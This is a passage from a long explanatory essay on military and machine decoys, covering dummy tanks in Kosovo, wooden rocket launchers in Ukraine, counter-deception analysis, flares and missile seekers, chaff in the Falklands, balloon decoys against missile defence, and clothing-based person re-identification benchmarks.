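- 9 had hit decoys.

Decoys account for nine of the 88 claims that NATO dropped. Nine is a minimum, because a burnt cardboard tank leaves little to find. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit dummies, decoys would account for 38% of all claims, and the share could be higher only if some of the accepted hits were also wrong. Across all types of target, NATO identified 25 strikes on decoys. The popular story that cardboard decoys fooled the air force comes in large part from the Yugoslav commander, who also claimed to have shot down 47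 NATO aircraft. Hiding the real tanks probably saved more of them than building decoys did.

### Wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine

In summer 2022 the United States supplied Ukraine with HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher for precise long-range rockets, and Russia wanted to destroy the launchers. That August, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine was putting out wooden copies. Russian drones filmed the copies and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at them. A senior Ukrainian official told the paper that the dummies had drawn at least ten of these missiles within a few weeks.

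The observer was again a person identifying targets by shape, this time on a video feed. Ukrainian and Russian forces have since tried similar tricks on drones with machine vision. Real launchers move off soon after firing, so an operator who waited for a better look risked losing a real one. If the operator recognized the wooden truck only after a missile had been launched at its reported position, it was too late to avoid wasting the missile.

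The Post saw photographs of the dummies, so there is little doubt that they existed. The figure of ten missiles is less certain, because it comes from an unnamed official on the side that benefits from it. A US diplomat told the paper that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Russia may have been hitting decoys, but it could equally have been exaggerating. Outside analysts did not widely accept the loss of a real launcher until March 2024, after a Russian drone filmed the strike.

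### When a decoy pays for itself

Reports of such dummies usually compare the price of the decoy with the price of the missile. The comparison is incomplete, because many decoys attract nothing. If a decoy costs D and has a probability q of drawing a weapon that costs C, it pays for itself in wasted weapons when

q × C > D.

If a wooden launcher costs $10,000 and a cruise missile costs $1 million, the launchers pay for themselves when one in a hundred draws a missile. The case for decoys is weaker against cheap bombs. By Barry's figures, NATO used about five munitions for each tank it claimed to have hit, so the nine false tanks may have absorbed around 50, nearly all of them unguided. That was a small loss for NATO, but Haun expects decoys to matter more as air forces come to depend on small stocks of expensive weapons.

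Decoys protect real targets as well as wasting the enemy's weapons. A missile that hits a wooden launcher cannot hit a real one, which is worth far more than the wood. Starfish sites could therefore be worthwhile even though the bombs they drew were cheap.

It may also explain why Ukrainian officials were willing to talk about a trick that was still working. Once Russian commanders know that many launchers are wooden, p falls for every launcher they see. If they then hold back their missiles, the dummies stop drawing fire, but the real launchers become safer.

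## How intelligence doctrine teaches people to detect decoys

The Russian drone operators who reported wooden decoys as rocket launchers in Ukraine could see little more than a shape on a video feed. Intelligence officers call detecting such tricks counter-deception. It covers what an observer should look for besides shape, and how much weight to give each clue.

Armed forces have generally put more effort into deceiving than into detecting deception. Harris (1973), in *Countering Strategic Deception*, found no public evidence that the United States had any systematic way of detecting foreign deception, though he admitted that the public record was unclear. US military dictionaries long defined counterdeception as neutralising or exploiting an enemy's deception, and treated identifying it as a job for the intelligence services. The Army's 2019 manual, *Army Support to Military Deception*,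 is mainly a guide to planning deceptions. Bennett and Waltz (2007) published a textbook on detecting and countering deception, *Counterdeception principles and applications for national security*, and the reviewer in *The Intelligence Officer's Bookshelf*, a CIA column, called the subject "long-neglected".

### Why every decoy has a flaw

R. V. Jones, a British physicist, ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry in the Second World War and helped uncover the radio beams that guided German bombers. In 1957 he published an article on the theory of practical joking and its relevance to physics. According to *Science Spoofs, Physics Pranks and Astronomical Antics* (2021), he thought humour and physics both depend on analogy and incongruity.

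In one hoax that Jones described, the joker rings a telephone several times and hangs up whenever the victim answers. He then rings again, pretending to be an engineer tracing the fault, and talks the victim through a series of tests that ends with the victim putting the telephone in a bucket of water. The victim already has evidence of a fault, and nothing he hears contradicts it, but the hoax would fail if he could see the caller. Jones concluded that a counterfeit is much easier to detect through several channels at once. He gave the example of naval mines that exploded only when they sensed a ship's magnetism, sound and water pressure together, and remarked that a decoy that can set off such a mine is getting very like a ship.

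Barton Whaley, a researcher at MIT, had just finished a long study of military deception when Harris gave him Jones's papers in 1970. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969) had already described deception as both simulating what is false and concealing what is true. Whaley later developed this into a theory of detection with Jeffrey Busby, an expert on conjuring.

Their argument applies easily to the wooden launcher. Its makers have to hide some of the decoy's real features, such as the wood, the low weight and the missing engine, and imitate some features of a real launcher, such as the cab and the rocket pod. They cannot do either perfectly, because a copy with every feature of a launcher would be a launcher, so some incongruity always remains. The deceiver has to deal with every incongruity because the observer needs to find only one.

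A decoy always differs from the real thing in some way, but the observer must know the real thing well to find the difference. A gosling that has never seen a goose cannot notice how a box differs from one. The observer's sensors must also be able to pick up the difference before it is time to act. A log and a gun barrel could look the same from 10,000 feet over Kosovo.

Real objects have oddities too. A launcher may have a cold engine because it has broken down, or stand in a strange place because its driver got lost. Even if every decoy has an oddity, an object with an oddity may still be real. The observer needs an oddity that is common among decoys and rare among real objects.

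A deceiver can even deliberately supply the incongruity that gives a decoy away. Before the battle of El Alamein in 1942, British camouflage officers set up dummy guns at Munassib, let the enemy work out that they were false, and then replaced them with real ones. The observers had correctly identified the dummies from their flaws, but their conclusion was no longer true after the swap.

### Which clues decide

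The best-known method for weighing such clues is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA set out in his 1999 book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. According to *Remembering Richards J. Heuer* (2018), an obituary in the agency's journal, he began with a statistical analysis of Soviet speeches and then studied how analysts' minds mislead them. The book's introduction, which *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023) reproduces, stresses that people cope badly with uncertainty, whether it is natural or created by deceivers.

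Analysts often start with the explanation they find most likely and look for evidence that fits it. Heuer's procedure is meant to prevent this:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, including deception.
2. List the evidence, including things one would expect to see but hasn't.
3. Take one item at a time and ask how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. Try to reject hypotheses, and prefer the one with the least evidence against it.
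5. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or faked.

The third step matters most for decoys. Heuer compares weak evidence to a fever, which tells a doctor that a patient is ill but says little about which illness it is. In the same way, a launcher-like outline is just what an observer would expect from a real launcher, but also from a good dummy. The effect of any observation E on the odds that the object is real is

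odds after = odds before × P(E | real) / P(E | dummy).

If E is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A hundred such observations may make the analyst feel more certain, but they still leave the odds unchanged. The bomb flashes that satellites recorded over Kosovo were observations of this kind.

Suppose an analyst has five observations of a suspected dummy launcher and starts with even odds that it is a dummy. The probabilities in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

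| Observation | If real | If dummy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape: the outline matches a launcher | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Heat: the engine area is warm | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Tracks: the wheel marks are too shallow for a launcher's weight | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1/12 |
| Crew: people are working around it | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Radio: a transmitter nearby is active | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Four of the five observations are what one would expect from a real launcher. Those four alone would give an 80% probability that it is real. But the tracks cut the odds to a twelfth, so the product of the five ratios is 1/3 and the probability falls to 25%. Shape and radio have no effect, and heat and crew together do not outweigh the tracks. An analyst who merely counted the clues on each side would have wrongly concluded that the launcher was probably real.

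Like the repeated checks described earlier, these clues have to be independent, but a deceiver who takes the trouble to post a crew will probably supply some heat too. If crew and heat always appeared together, they would multiply the odds by 2 instead of 4, and the probability that the launcher is real would fall to 14%.

A decoy's makers try to raise the probabilities in the "If dummy" column. A crude dummy would seldom look right from above, so a matching outline would once have been good evidence that the object was real. By copying the outline well, the makers raised its probability in that column from near zero to 0.95 and made the clue worthless. They can do the same with any feature they control. The tracks are useful because the makers either didn't think of them or couldn't fake them.

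For this reason, evidence from a channel that the deceiver does not control is usually the most useful. A channel that seems independent may not be, as with the British decoy fires along the German radio beams. The channel must also carry information that differs between real objects and dummies. US joint doctrine calls the deceiver's problem "Jones' dilemma". Deception becomes harder as the target gains more sources that can confirm the truth, but more convincing as the deceiver manipulates more of them.

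The absence of something can be evidence too, though people tend to overlook it. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, cites an experiment in which experts largely failed to notice when researchers left out parts of a diagram of everything that could go wrong in a complex system. Heuer advises analysts to ask what a hypothesis should have produced, and how likely they were to see it. Suppose a real launcher has an 80% chance of a visit from a supply lorry in the next two days, and the observer has a 50% chance of spotting one. The probability of seeing no lorry is then 60% even if the launcher is real. If nobody would ever supply a dummy, seeing no lorry multiplies the odds that the launcher is real by 0.6, so it is fairly weak evidence of a decoy.

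It is less clear that analysts do better with the full procedure. In an experiment that Mandeep Dhami and colleagues published in 2019, 50 intelligence analysts worked on a problem with or without it. Those trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favoured hypothesis was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. The arithmetic of the ratios is sound, but an analyst has to supply the numbers, so the answer will be poor if the analyst misjudges what a dummy would look like.

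### How often deception has worked

Even if every deception leaves incongruities, Whaley's historical counts suggest that victims seldom find them. He collected every case he could find of strategic surprise or strategic deception at the start of a war, campaign or major battle between 1914 and 1968, which gave him 68 cases from 16 wars. One side used deception in 56 of the 67 cases in his main table, and it achieved surprise in 49 of those 56, or 88%. In a separate set of 47 smaller operations, 28 involved deception, and 25 of those achieved surprise.

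These percentages are probably too high. Only six of the cases were already labelled as deceptions when Whaley came across them. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for deception, "even faint hints" of it, whenever a source reported surprise. He therefore searched hardest in cases where the attack had succeeded. A deception that failed, or that the enemy never noticed, was less likely to be counted.

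There is also no good figure to compare them with. Whaley added 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception, but he selected them as a contrast, so their number doesn't show how often attackers achieve surprise without deceiving anyone. He warned that his cases were not a statistical sample and that such counts cannot prove causation.

The counts support only the claim that armies seldom saw through a large deception in time to avoid surprise. The 88% figure is not the chance that a decoy will fool someone, because dummy installations appeared in 44 of the operations, usually alongside other methods such as feints, planted rumours and false radio traffic. A general could also identify every dummy tank correctly and still be surprised by the date of an attack.

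Experience with deception did not seem to protect people from it. Whaley considered the British the most methodical deceivers of the Second World War, yet Hitler's pretence that he still meant to invade Britain kept about 25 British divisions at home for some 18 months. Whaley also found that deceivers could reuse the same few tricks. An old trick works as long as its message fits what the victim already expects.

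Heuer explains this through the psychology of belief. Strengthening an existing belief is much easier than changing one, a rule that US doctrine calls Magruder's principle. People fit new evidence to what they already believe, including evidence that should count against it. In one wartime case, British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent whom it secretly controlled, so that the Germans would trust its other double agents more. No matter how blatantly the man behaved, the Germans explained away the many incongruities and went on believing he was loyal.

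Whaley thought telling analysts to be alert was almost useless without a method. He suggested, among other things, studying the decoys themselves. Analysts who identified a dummy usually removed it from their maps of enemy forces, and he found no one who mapped the dummies separately to look for a pattern. A tracker that merely rejects decoys loses information in the same way, because a deceiver puts dummies where he wants the enemy to look. A cluster of false tanks in the north, for example, is some evidence that the real attack will come elsewhere.

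### The cost of suspicion

Being more suspicious of decoys also makes people more likely to reject the real thing. Suppose the same launcher is on hard ground, where it leaves no tracks, and the remaining clues multiply the odds that it is real by 4. An analyst who began with even odds would put the probability that it is real at 80%. One who had heard that nine launchers in ten were wooden would put it at 31%, and might ignore a real launcher that had passed every available check. This reasoning is correct if the rumour is true, but a false rumour can protect the enemy's launchers even if the enemy has built no dummies.

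Whaley came across ten cases in which one side obtained detailed documents about the other's plans. Five sets were fakes, such as the papers in a haversack that the British dropped near Gaza in 1917, and the recipients believed all five. The other five were genuine and had been lost by accident, but the recipients dismissed four of them. These armies had plenty of suspicion but mostly applied it to the wrong documents. The sample is tiny, though, and it makes suspicion look worse than it was, because Whaley drew it from operations that involved surprise or deception. An army that believes a genuine plan is less likely to be surprised, so the sample would have missed some cases in which recipients rightly believed genuine documents.

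A true warning can also look false if the attacker then postpones the attack. In Whaley's data, at least one false alert came before 17 of the 102 operations that achieved surprise, but before only 3 of the 61 that did not. In at least five of the 17, some of the earlier warnings had been accurate, but the attacker had then postponed. Attackers postponed 44% of the operations that had a planned date. Several excellent sources lost credibility this way shortly before they sent their final, correct warnings.

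Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected in 1964. An earlier defector had told the CIA to expect false ones, and some of its officers decided that Nosenko was a plant. The agency detained him for more than three years before eventually accepting him as genuine. Heuer uses the case to illustrate how analysts who assume deception can make almost any evidence fit it. They can take a mistake in a defector's story as a sign that he is lying, and an accurate detail as a secret the KGB gave away to make him believable.

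The ratio rules out this reasoning, because accurate and inaccurate answers to the same question cannot both be evidence of deception. If a planted defector is more likely than a genuine one to get a detail right, he must be less likely to get it wrong, so a mistake would be evidence that he is genuine. An analyst can avoid this error by deciding in advance which answers would suggest a plant, and how strongly.

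Heuer thinks several biases lead analysts to see deception that isn't there. People prefer orderly explanations, such as deception, to accident or incompetence, and detecting deception looks clever. Famous hoaxes are also easier to remember than the many operations that involved no attempt to deceive. Knowing about these biases does little to remove them, since people in experiments kept making the same errors even after researchers had explained the biases to them.

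Heuer recommends practical aids to analysis and, in some circumstances, a special staff to look for deception. Such a staff could make sure that somebody considers deception, but it would probably find too many decoys. Heuer notes that officers whose job is to watch for an attack tend to overestimate the chance of one, because they have trained for it and can easily imagine it.

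## Heat-seeking missiles and flares, interceptors and balloons

An intelligence officer who suspects a decoy can often wait for another photograph, but a missile has only seconds, so its designers must decide years in advance which clues it will use. Over the decades, heat-seeking missiles have used more and better clues, which has made decoys harder to build but not useless. Interceptors that try to hit nuclear warheads in space have a harder problem, because movement, one of the best clues for recognizing a flare, doesn't distinguish a decoy from a warhead in a vacuum.

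### How an early missile followed heat

Heat-seeking missiles entered service in the mid-1950s. A jet engine gives off a lot of infrared radiation, and the missile's seeker, the sensor in its nose, measured this radiation without forming a picture. Designs varied, but a typical seeker worked in four steps:

1. Optics focused the infrared light from ahead onto a spinning disc with clear and opaque sections.
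2. A single detector behind the disc measured how much light came through.
3. A hot point away from the centre of the view made the detector's signal rise and fall as the disc turned. The timing of these pulses showed which way the point lay.
4. The seeker turned towards the point, and the missile steered to follow.

This missile's score s(x) measured only brightness, whereas the person-following robot's measured resemblance to a stored image. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud could attract the seeker. The astronaut Wally Schirra recalled watching a seeker follow his cigarette at the laboratory that developed the American Sidewinder missile.

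A flare is a decoy that burns brightly in the infrared. An early seeker with an aircraft and a flare in view did not choose between them. Their pulses added together in the one detector, so the seeker pointed somewhere in between, closer to the brighter source. Roughly,

aim point = (B₁ × x₁ + B₂ × x₂) / (B₁ + B₂),

where B₁ and x₁ are the brightness and position of the aircraft, and B₂ and x₂ those of the flare. If the flare is four times as bright, the seeker aims 80% of the way from the aircraft to the flare. As the flare falls behind, the aim point moves with it. The seeker's view is typically only one or two degrees wide, so the aircraft soon leaves it. The flare is then the only hot point in view, and the missile rarely finds the aircraft again.

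The flare is a superstimulus, like the red rod that attracted gull chicks. The seeker did not reject sources too bright to be an engine, so decoy makers could draw it away by making the flare brighter than the engine.

But a flare works only if somebody releases it in time. A heat-seeking missile sends out no signal, so a crew may not know one is coming. By one count, such missiles caused 90% of American air combat losses between 1984 and 2009, long after flares had become common.

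### What later seekers added

The simplest improvement was to measure colour. A hotter object gives off relatively more of its infrared at short wavelengths, and a simple flare burns hotter than the parts of an aircraft that a seeker sees. A seeker that measures two bands can compare them:

colour ratio = brightness in the short band / brightness in the long band.

Making a flare brighter multiplies both numbers by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the extra brightness no longer helps. Flare makers had to develop materials that burn with a ratio closer to an aircraft's.

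Seekers can also distinguish flares from aircraft by their motion. A simple flare has no engine, so the air slows it sharply as soon as it leaves the aircraft. A sudden jump in brightness suggests a flare, so the seeker can keep turning at its previous rate for a moment and then track the source that is still moving like an aircraft. Decoy makers responded with flares that have small motors or a streamlined shape, which keep up with the aircraft for longer.

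More recent seekers use a grid of detectors to form an image, which helps them distinguish the outline of an aircraft from the small bright blob of an ordinary flare. Some decoys now spread burning material over a wider area to produce a larger shape or hide the aircraft behind it. Imaging seekers are much like the video trackers described at the start and can make some of the same mistakes.

A flare once only had to be hot and bright. To capture a modern seeker, it may also need the right colour, speed and shape at the same time. The naval mines that R. V. Jones described posed the same problem. An aircraft's crew also may not know which kind of missile is approaching, so the aircraft has to carry several kinds of flare in a limited space.

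Releasing more flares is a poor substitute for better ones. Suppose one flare captures an old seeker 80% of the time and a new seeker 20% of the time. If each flare were an independent attempt, two would have a 96% chance of capturing the old seeker, and 14 would have about the same chance against the new one. But identical flares are not independent, because a seeker that rejects one for its colour will probably reject the other 13 too.

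Each new test also adds a risk that the missile will reject a real aircraft. When a pilot lights the afterburner, for instance, the jet suddenly looks brighter, much as it does when it releases a flare. A seeker that reacts too readily to such a jump in brightness may ignore its real target.

In the Falklands War of 1982, Sidewinder missiles sensitive enough to track an aircraft from any direction destroyed their targets in 82% of firings. Early versions had done so in 14% to 19% of firings in Vietnam. Air forces hurried to fit their aircraft with flares, and the next version of the missile was better at rejecting them.

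### Lamps and lasers

Engineers also found a way to defeat the seeker without a decoy. A jammer on the aircraft flashes an infrared lamp at close to the rate at which the seeker's disc chops the light. The extra pulses cause the missile's electronics to place the target off to one side, so the missile steers away. The missile is still tracking the aircraft, but its estimate of the aircraft's position is wrong.

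A little false light was enough to mislead early seekers, but newer ones take far more relative to the aircraft's own heat, more than a lamp that shines in all directions can supply. Directed systems concentrate the light. Sensors on the aircraft detect the launch, a turret turns towards the missile, and a laser shines into its seeker. In August 2015 the US Army chose Northrop Grumman to build such a system for its helicopters.

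An imaging seeker may have no spinning disc for the laser to interfere with, so the laser may have to dazzle its detectors instead. Any such system still depends on detecting the launch, and it costs much more than a flare. The laser has not ended the contest between missiles and countermeasures either, but it has made it more expensive.

### The Atlantic Conveyor

The Falklands War also showed what can happen to a missile after a decoy has worked. On 25 May 1982, two Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles at a group of British ships that included the carriers Hermes and Invincible. An Exocet flies towards its target's expected position, then switches on its radar to search for a ship. British warships fired chaff, clouds of thin reflective strips that can resemble a ship on a missile's radar.

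Both missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship the government had requisitioned to carry aircraft and stores. It had no chaff of its own. Twelve men died, and the government's list of lost cargo in Hansard (1982) included three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters. British troops then had to cross much of the islands on foot.

According to Hansard (1983), an MP asked how the missiles aimed at Hermes had been deflected. The minister, Peter Blaker, replied that ships had fired chaff, and that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area. He did not say that the chaff had diverted the missiles.

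Think Defence, a British defence blog, quotes the official Board of Inquiry's finding that two Exocets struck the Atlantic Conveyor on the port side near the stern while the ship was turning to port. The blog itself says that the chaff lured the missiles, which flew through the cloud and then detected the ship. A sailor from the frigate Alacrity also recalled that the missiles continued past his ship and searched for the next large object.

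A more cautious private reconstruction on the website *Atlantic Conveyor*, which draws on research by Gordon Brooks, suggests that chaff may have distracted the missiles at first, before they discarded it and searched again. The two accounts also name different ships as the source of the chaff. Nobody on the ships could see what the missiles' radars had selected, so the chaff's role is an inference, though a reasonable one.

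The reconstruction also suggests that the missiles did not home in on Hermes, the larger ship, because it had turned its bow towards them, which made its radar echo smaller. The Atlantic Conveyor needed to turn 40 degrees to port to point its stern at the missiles, but it received an order to turn to port onto a compass course of 040 degrees, which would have put it side-on to them. Somebody may have garbled the instruction. The Board's wording only partly fits this explanation. It describes the ship as "passing through approximately 90 degrees" when the missiles struck. If that means the compass heading, the ship was about halfway between stern-on and side-on.

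A missile that flies through a cloud of chaff hits nothing solid, so it is undamaged and its radar keeps looking for the best match in its search area. Once the warships and the chaff were no longer candidates, the best match was another ship. The defence had protected Hermes, but for the group as a whole it had at best exchanged one ship for another. The result would have been different if the missiles had followed the decoy until they ran out of fuel, or if no other ship had been within their search area. Ships in a group therefore need to plan their decoys jointly, since a missile that one ship diverts may find a more valuable one nearby.

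### Why a balloon keeps up with a warhead

An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for three to five minutes and then releases its warhead, which coasts through space for another 20 to 30 minutes. The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that are meant to destroy warheads while they coast, a phase called midcourse. Each interceptor carries a kill vehicle, a small craft that finds the warhead with infrared sensors and rams it.

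If air were present, a light decoy would soon give itself away. Drag slows an object by

deceleration = ½ × ρ × v² × C × A / m,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C a number that depends on shape, A the frontal area and m the mass. A balloon with the size and shape of a warhead but a thousandth of its mass would slow down a thousand times as sharply. A flare falls behind an aircraft for a similar reason.

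In space ρ is almost zero, and only gravity matters. Gravity pulls harder on a heavy object, but a heavy object also needs more force to accelerate it. For an object at distance r from the centre of the Earth,

m × acceleration = G × M × m / r²,

where M is the Earth's mass and G is a constant. The m on each side cancels, so a balloon and a warhead that start with the same velocity follow the same path. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott demonstrated this on the Moon by dropping a hammer and a feather, which landed together.

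An object's weight can be estimated from how quickly air slows it, but this doesn't work in a vacuum. According to the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the atmosphere separates light decoys from a warhead only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. An interceptor that waits for this has to be close to the warhead's target, so it can protect a city or a base but not a country.

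Israel's Iron Dome and the American Patriot intercept shorter-range missiles inside the atmosphere, where lightweight decoys don't work. This is one reason their success is weak evidence about defense against intercontinental missiles.

A warhead travels with distractors such as the missile's last stage, pieces of insulation and fragments of unburned fuel. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, defines discrimination as telling warheads apart from all the objects around them, whether or not anyone put those objects there to deceive, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The kill vehicle has little time to do this with its own sensors. It first sees the objects as points of light about a minute before impact, and the American Physical Society estimates that it cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

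### Hiding the warhead in a balloon

When the defence can't tell a warhead from decoys by their motion, it can still compare how they look on radar, in infrared and in visible light. Instead of making decoys that match the warhead in all three, the attacker can disguise the warhead as a decoy, which is called anti-simulation. The attacker puts the warhead inside a balloon and releases it with many empty balloons.

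The warhead is hidden inside one of the balloons, so the defence cannot tell by appearance which one holds it, even if it knows exactly what a warhead looks like. The balloons do not have to match. If each looks a little different, the defence cannot pick out the one with the warhead for being unusual, because all the others are unusual too.

The defence might still identify a warhead by its heat or its effect on the balloon's motion. Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Countermeasures*, a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT, that an attacker could prevent the defence from using either clue.

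The defence can try to shoot at everything. The American Physical Society expects it to fire four or five interceptors at each object that it cannot rule out, and its interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, or 55%. Suppose that this rate holds in a real attack and that each shot is independent. The chance of destroying a single warhead with all 44 interceptors then depends on how many objects could be the warhead:

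| Possible warheads | Interceptors for each | Chance of destroying the real one |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 96% |
| 22 | 2 | 80% |
| 44 | 1 | 55% |
| 88 | 1 for every second object | 28% |

The defence would therefore use up its entire stock on one missile with ten balloons if it fired four interceptors at each object. If ten missiles each released a warhead and one balloon, the defence could fire two interceptors at every object and would have about a 10% chance of stopping all ten warheads.

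These figures are probably generous, because the tests followed scripts and real shots would not be independent if the same error sent them all towards the wrong object. The attacker also spends much less than the defence. Current interceptors cost about $70 million each, so firing four at an empty balloon would cost about $280 million.

### What the studies concluded, and the replies

Sessler and colleagues assessed a planned version of the American system in April 2000, shortly before President Clinton was due to decide whether to deploy it. They assumed the defence would have every sensor and interceptor planned for 2010 or later, and still found that it would fail against a limited attack by a country with few missiles. They considered three countermeasures in detail: balloons with anti-simulation, a cooled cover that hides a warhead from infrared sensors, and, for chemical or biological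 weapons, many small warheads in place of one. They recommended that the United States shelve the plan.

General Ronald Kadish, who ran the agency developing the system, told Congress that its purpose was to stop a limited attack with "unsophisticated countermeasures" by a country such as North Korea, Iran or Iraq (Kadish, 2000). His statement does not contradict the study's physics, but it assumes a less capable opponent.

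The dispute is therefore largely about what such an opponent could build. The study assumed that a country's skill at countermeasures would be consistent with its skill at missiles, as a member of the study group explained for the Nautilus Institute. One critic objected that this put no upper limit on the attacker's abilities. The assumption seems reasonable for simple balloons, since a long-range missile is much harder to build. It is less certain for a complete set of decoys that has to work the first time. American intelligence agencies gave the study some support in 1999, judging that countries such as North Korea would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles.

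It is harder to establish what such countries have built. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* notes that comprehensive histories are rare because of secrecy. In June 2024 North Korea said it had tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy. South Korean video suggests that the test failed, but the test does show that North Korea is trying to develop decoys.

A quarter-century after Sessler and colleagues, the American Physical Society reached a similar conclusion about GMD, the system the United States built. It expects that over the next 15 years GMD will not reliably protect against anything beyond the simplest attacks by a few relatively unsophisticated missiles. The two studies are not fully independent, because Steve Fetter worked on both and Laura Grego, a co-chair of the later one, works at the Union of Concerned Scientists. But a 2012 National Academies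 report requested by Congress also called telling warheads from other objects the most formidable challenge for midcourse defence.

The test record supports them. When tests included decoys, the test designers made the decoys much brighter or much dimmer than the target, and the interceptor was programmed in advance to use that difference. This is like testing the person-following robot in a crowd where nobody else wears red. Such a test can show that the kill vehicle steers well, but it is weak evidence of whether the vehicle could find a warhead among similar balloons. As of 2021, no flight test of the system had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures.

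The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, rejected the physicists' conclusion when an earlier edition of their study appeared. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the agency cited recent successful tests, praise from senior officers and a favourable report by the Pentagon's testing office. In 2024 that office again concluded that GMD had shown it could defend the country against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures".

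This is closer to the physicists' view than it sounds. Both sides allow that the system might stop a few missiles that carry simple countermeasures, although the physicists doubt its reliability even then. They disagree more about whether a real attacker would use only simple ones. The tests give little reason to trust the system against anti-simulation, though they cannot show which countermeasures an attacker would choose.

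### The position in 2026

In 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, which became known as Golden Dome. According to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*, he said it would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) welcomed it as the boldest missile defence project since Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* repeats the objection that the Pentagon has made little progress in telling warheads from decoys.

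GMD was still the current midcourse system in April 2026, when Frederick Lamb, the chair of the American Physical Society's study, reviewed the plans in *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026). A new interceptor, which the Pentagon expected to begin entering service in 2028, will carry several kill vehicles, so it could attack more objects. That would improve the figures in the table, but an attacker could respond with more balloons.

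A better solution would be to find a feature that still separates a full balloon from an empty one. The National Academies proposed watching the objects for much longer with several radars and infrared sensors together, and checking the result of each shot before firing again. The Pentagon chose smaller improvements to the existing system. It also funded work on drones that would use lasers to tell the objects apart, but its budget request for 2022 included no money for them.

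The defence could also attack a missile while its engines are burning, when it produces a bright plume and has not yet released its warhead or decoys. This avoids the problem of the balloons but leaves only a few minutes to hit the missile. The American Physical Society calculates that the defence would need many hundreds, or even thousands, of interceptors in low orbit to guarantee that one was within reach of a single missile from a single site. An attacker could respond by launching several missiles at almost the same time.

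## Networks that recognise a person by their clothes

A missile tries to keep its target in view until it hits, but a network of surveillance cameras often loses sight of people. When a woman leaves one camera's view and enters another's several minutes later, software has to pick her out from everyone else who has passed. Engineers call this re-identification. A tracker on a single camera can search near her position in the last frame, but re-identification software often has only small, blurry pictures of whole bodies. Faces are hard to make out in them, so clothes are usually the easiest thing to match.

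### How the software finds a match

A search starts from one image of the wanted person, the query. The software compares it with a gallery, a stored collection of images from other cameras. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train a neural network on images labelled with the identity of the person in each.
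2. Use the network to turn the query and every gallery image into embeddings.
3. Measure the distance from the query's embedding to each of the others, and list the gallery images from nearest to farthest.

The people in the gallery are normally strangers to the network, as *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2026) explains, so it cannot simply learn a list of names. It has to learn an arrangement in which any one person's images lie close together. A common way to train this uses three images at a time: an image a, a second image p of the same person, and an image n of somebody else. The training error is

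loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m),

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a gap that the designer chooses. The loss is zero only if the other person's image is farther away than the same person's by at least m. Otherwise, training pulls p towards a and pushes n away. In effect, it enforces the positive margin described at the start, measured in distances instead of similarity scores, but only for the people in the training set.

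This procedure does not specify what should make two images similar. If each person in the training set wears a single outfit in all their pictures, a network can get a low loss by matching outfits.

### Two ways to score a search

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the nearest gallery image shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) also depends on where that person's other images fall when the gallery is ranked from nearest to farthest. The precision at each correct image is the share of images up to and including it that are correct. A query's average precision is the mean of these shares, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all queries.

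Suppose the gallery contains three images of Anna and two of Ben:

| Query | Positions of the correct images | Share correct at each | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 3, 6 | 1/1, 2/3, 3/6 | 0.72 |
| Ben | 2, 4 | 1/2, 2/4 | 0.50 |

Only Anna's search puts the right person first, so rank-1 accuracy is 50%, while mAP is 61%. Rank-1 matters most to a guard who needs a single sighting, but an investigator who wants to reconstruct a person's whole route needs a high mAP.

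### What happens when people change

The best-known benchmark, Market-1501, contains 32,668 images of 1,501 people, taken by six cameras outside a supermarket near Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to *Person Re-Identification System at Semantic Level based on Pedestrian Attributes Ontology* (2025). Each person wears the same clothes in every image. When the benchmark appeared in 2015, the best rank-1 accuracy was 44.4%. The survey *Evolution of ReID* (2025) reports 97.6% for the network PersonViT.

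Two other benchmarks test whether networks can recognise people who have changed clothes. PRCC has 221 people with two outfits each, and LTCC has 152 people with two to 14 outfits each. The table compares some of the best recent results, including those from *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) and *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Clothes | Rank-1 | mAP | Source |
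|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Same | 97.6% | 95.0% | *Evolution of ReID* |
| PRCC | Same | 100% | 99.4% | Nir and colleagues |
| PRCC | Changed | 74.5% | 70.0% | Nir and colleagues |
| LTCC | Same | 89.2% | 75.4% | Xiao and colleagues |
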